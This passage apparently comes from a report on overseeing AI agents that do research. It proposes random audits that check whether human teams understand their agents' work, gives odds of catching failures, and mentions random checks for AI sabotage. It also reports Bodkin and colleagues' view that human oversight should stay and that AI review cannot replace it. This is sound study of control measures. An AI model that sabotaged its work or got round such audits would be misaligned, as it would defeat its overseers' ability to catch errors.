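At least one person on the team must be able to answer each important question about the design, the code and the decisions behind them. The standard for experimental results is lower, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers can't yet do that. What a team learns just before the meeting doesn't count. The laboratory is not allowed to punish individuals for a failed audit, which should make them less inclined to bluff.

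As with random checks for sabotage, a fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If 25% of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, 17 audits at the 25% rate would have about a 90% chance of finding a failure.

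The auditors give a verdict on the team rather than on the AI's work. A team can understand its work thoroughly and still make a mistake that neither it nor the auditors notice. Nobody has yet piloted the audits, so there is no evidence on whether teams that pass catch more of their agents' errors than teams that fail.

Like MONA, the audits would rule out some good work that people don't understand, such as a better way to train models whose design no one on the team can explain. This loss is likely to grow as agents become more capable than the staff. Bodkin and colleagues think the requirement should stay until someone can make a strong case that automated research is safe without human oversight. They don't consider review by other AI systems an adequate substitute.
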